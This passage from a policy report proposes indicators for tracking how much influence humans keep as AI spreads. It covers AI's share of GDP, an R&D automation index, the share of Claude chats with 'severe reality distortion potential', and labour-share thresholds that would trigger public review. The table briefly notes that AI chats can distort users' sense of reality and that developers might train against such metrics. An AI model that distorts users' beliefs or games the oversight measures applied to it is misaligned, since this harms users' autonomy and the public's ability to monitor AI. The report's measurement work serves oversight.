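| AI's share of GDP | No established figure | Partly | Not without an agreed definition | Poorly: firms can relabel income | Tax authorities |
| Corporate decisions mainly made by AI | No established figure | Closely, if approval is more than a formality | Only inside companies | Poorly | Boards, regulators |
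| R&D Automation Index | 26% led by Claude, August 2026 | Partly: who does the work | At one company | Poorly while self-rated | AI companies, regulators |
| AI's share of popular content | No established figure | Partly | Patchy | Poorly: authors can hide AI use | Platforms |
| Complexity of legislation | No agreed scale | Weakly | The texts are public | Poorly | Legislatures |
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% of Claude chats, December 2025 | Individuals' autonomy only | At one company | Poorly if developers train against it | AI companies |
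| Formal measures of power | None for a real country | Closely for one person, poorly for groups | No | Depends on who lists the goals | Designers of AI systems |

Governments could publish the first two, along with the share of household spending that comes from transfers, with little new data. They could also start planted-error tests in their own offices, since they control both the officials and the software.

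Most of the other useful data belong to AI companies. Sharma and colleagues have published their rating instructions, so other chatbot companies could repeat the study within months. Anthropic already reports how much autonomy people give Claude in its Economic Index. Those figures could be combined with data on how often users change or reject the results. Regulators could ask every company for the same figures and have outside raters check them. The same reports could include the homogenisation ratio and the signs of a patchwork AGI, which concern shared failures and collective ability rather than human influence.

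Measuring AI's share of GDP or scoring overall human influence will have to wait until people agree on definitions. Existing figures will do little good unless somebody decides in advance how to respond when they change. A government could, for example, commit to a public review if labour's share fell below 50% for two years in a row. Nobody knows whether 50% is the right threshold, and Kulveit and colleagues list such tipping points as another open question. But setting a somewhat arbitrary threshold now would at least make it harder to dismiss each year's decline as too small to matter.
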